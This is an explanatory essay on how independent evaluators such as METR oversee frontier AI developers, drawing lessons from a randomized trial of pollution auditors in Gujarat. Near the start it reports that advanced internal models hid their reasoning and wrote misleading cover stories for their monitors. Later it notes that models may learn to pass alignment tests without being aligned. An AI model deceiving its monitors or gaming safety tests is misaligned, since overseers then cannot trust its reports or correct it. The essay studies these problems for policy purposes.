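*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November 2026 many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

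Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use only. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

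This is weaker evidence than a leaked test result. The sources are anonymous, "many" could mean 50 people or 1,000, and frightened people are more likely than others to call a journalist. But the companies have presumably recorded any cases of models hiding their reasoning, so an inspector with access to the tests could check that claim.

The article also doesn't show that either company has hidden the general danger. Altman has publicly promoted his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The public still lacks details such as how often the models deceived their monitors and who decided to continue the tests. Because the feared harm is catastrophic, SB 53 might protect an employee who reported those details to the authorities or to people inside the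 company who could act. An employee who told Axios would not have that protection and could be fired.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Inspectors can see a company's evidence without risking their careers, but they may still depend on the company. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, shows how much this dependence can matter. The state required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire a different one the following year.

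In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial with 473 factories. At about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors by lot instead of letting them compete for the work, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of these factories soon after the audits, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

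Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particles in their smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were choosing the numbers instead of measuring them.

In Gujarat, auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

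The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd.

Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from independence alone. An auditor the factory couldn't dismiss might still have invented numbers if nobody had repeated the measurements.

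### How independent AI evaluators are

METR, a non-profit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, is the best-known outside evaluator of AI models. Its position is unlike that of either group of auditors in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector? | The factory | A random draw | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund | Mainly METR's donors |
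| Who repeats the work? | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for a random sample | Nobody with the same access |
| Who receives the results? | The state regulator | The state regulator | The public, after redactions |

METR has long said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits. It therefore depends much less on the companies it evaluates than the old auditors did on theirs. But it can't evaluate an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, and it could lose that access after a harsh report.

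In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted.

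The complaint about social ties is serious but hard to fix quickly, since few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them know one another. The American nuclear regulator has a similar problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, so it limits how long each can stay at one site. The last complaint matters more, because AI companies can ask embedded evaluators to leave. Anthropic's chief executive compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but banks don't have that power over their supervisors.

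Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's conditions for independence, which include that evaluators own no shares in the company they evaluate. It announced in October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that, under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require it to redact certain sensitive information.

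### What METR could see, conclude and publish

METR's record so far is better than its critics might expect. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and it also criticised the survey's sample size and wording. METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

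The miscount may have been carelessness, but it made the model look safer. Readers of Anthropic's summary would have had little chance of noticing it.

On October 20, Jurkovic and colleagues published a review for METR of whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. The three reviewers did not yet have the new access, and based their review only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report.

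They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. As models improve, their limited ability will no longer keep the risk low, though good safeguards might still help.

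The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Leaving them out meets the definition of minimising a known risk, whatever the reason, and only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the omission. The public now knows about this assessment but still can't see the examples, so outside readers can't judge how much weaker the monitoring seemed.

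METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research drew on far more private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could at least state when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its own findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa reports one figure that became public, a speed-up of 1.97 times, which METR calculated from the private report as the value implied by one indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two".

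Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside inspectors need to do more than review the evidence privately and publish a verdict for this kind of risk. Auditors can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to add them up, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape control. A model that passes an alignment test may only have learned to pass such tests. If the public sees METR's judgement but not the evidence, other researchers can't find METR's mistakes the way METR found Anthropic's.

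For the same reason, the Gujarat reforms would not work as well in AI. A smoke measurement has a correct answer, so an engineer can repeat it with a second instrument and show that the first auditor was wrong. But two honest evaluators can read the same transcript of a model's reasoning and disagree about whether the model was hiding something. Repeating the work would catch a counting error in a survey or an omitted example, but it would settle fewer disagreements about what the evidence means.

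The other reforms would carry over more easily. A public body could assign evaluators to developers, pay them from a levy on the industry and give a second team the same confidential access to check part of the work. This confidential check would meet Anthropic's objection that publishing some of the evidence would help its rivals, though it would not satisfy Cotra. Choosing evaluators at random would help little at first, because so few groups are qualified. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

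A bill in Congress could create some outside inspection of AI companies. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the July proposal, which calls for audits of frontier developers and published transparency reports. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, the audits could repeat the original mistake in Gujarat, where companies did the same.

The reports in Gujarat also went to a regulator that could fine or close a factory. METR has no such regulator to enforce its findings. If its six evaluators concluded that one of Anthropic's internal models was too dangerous to keep running, they could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic would still decide whether to switch the model off.
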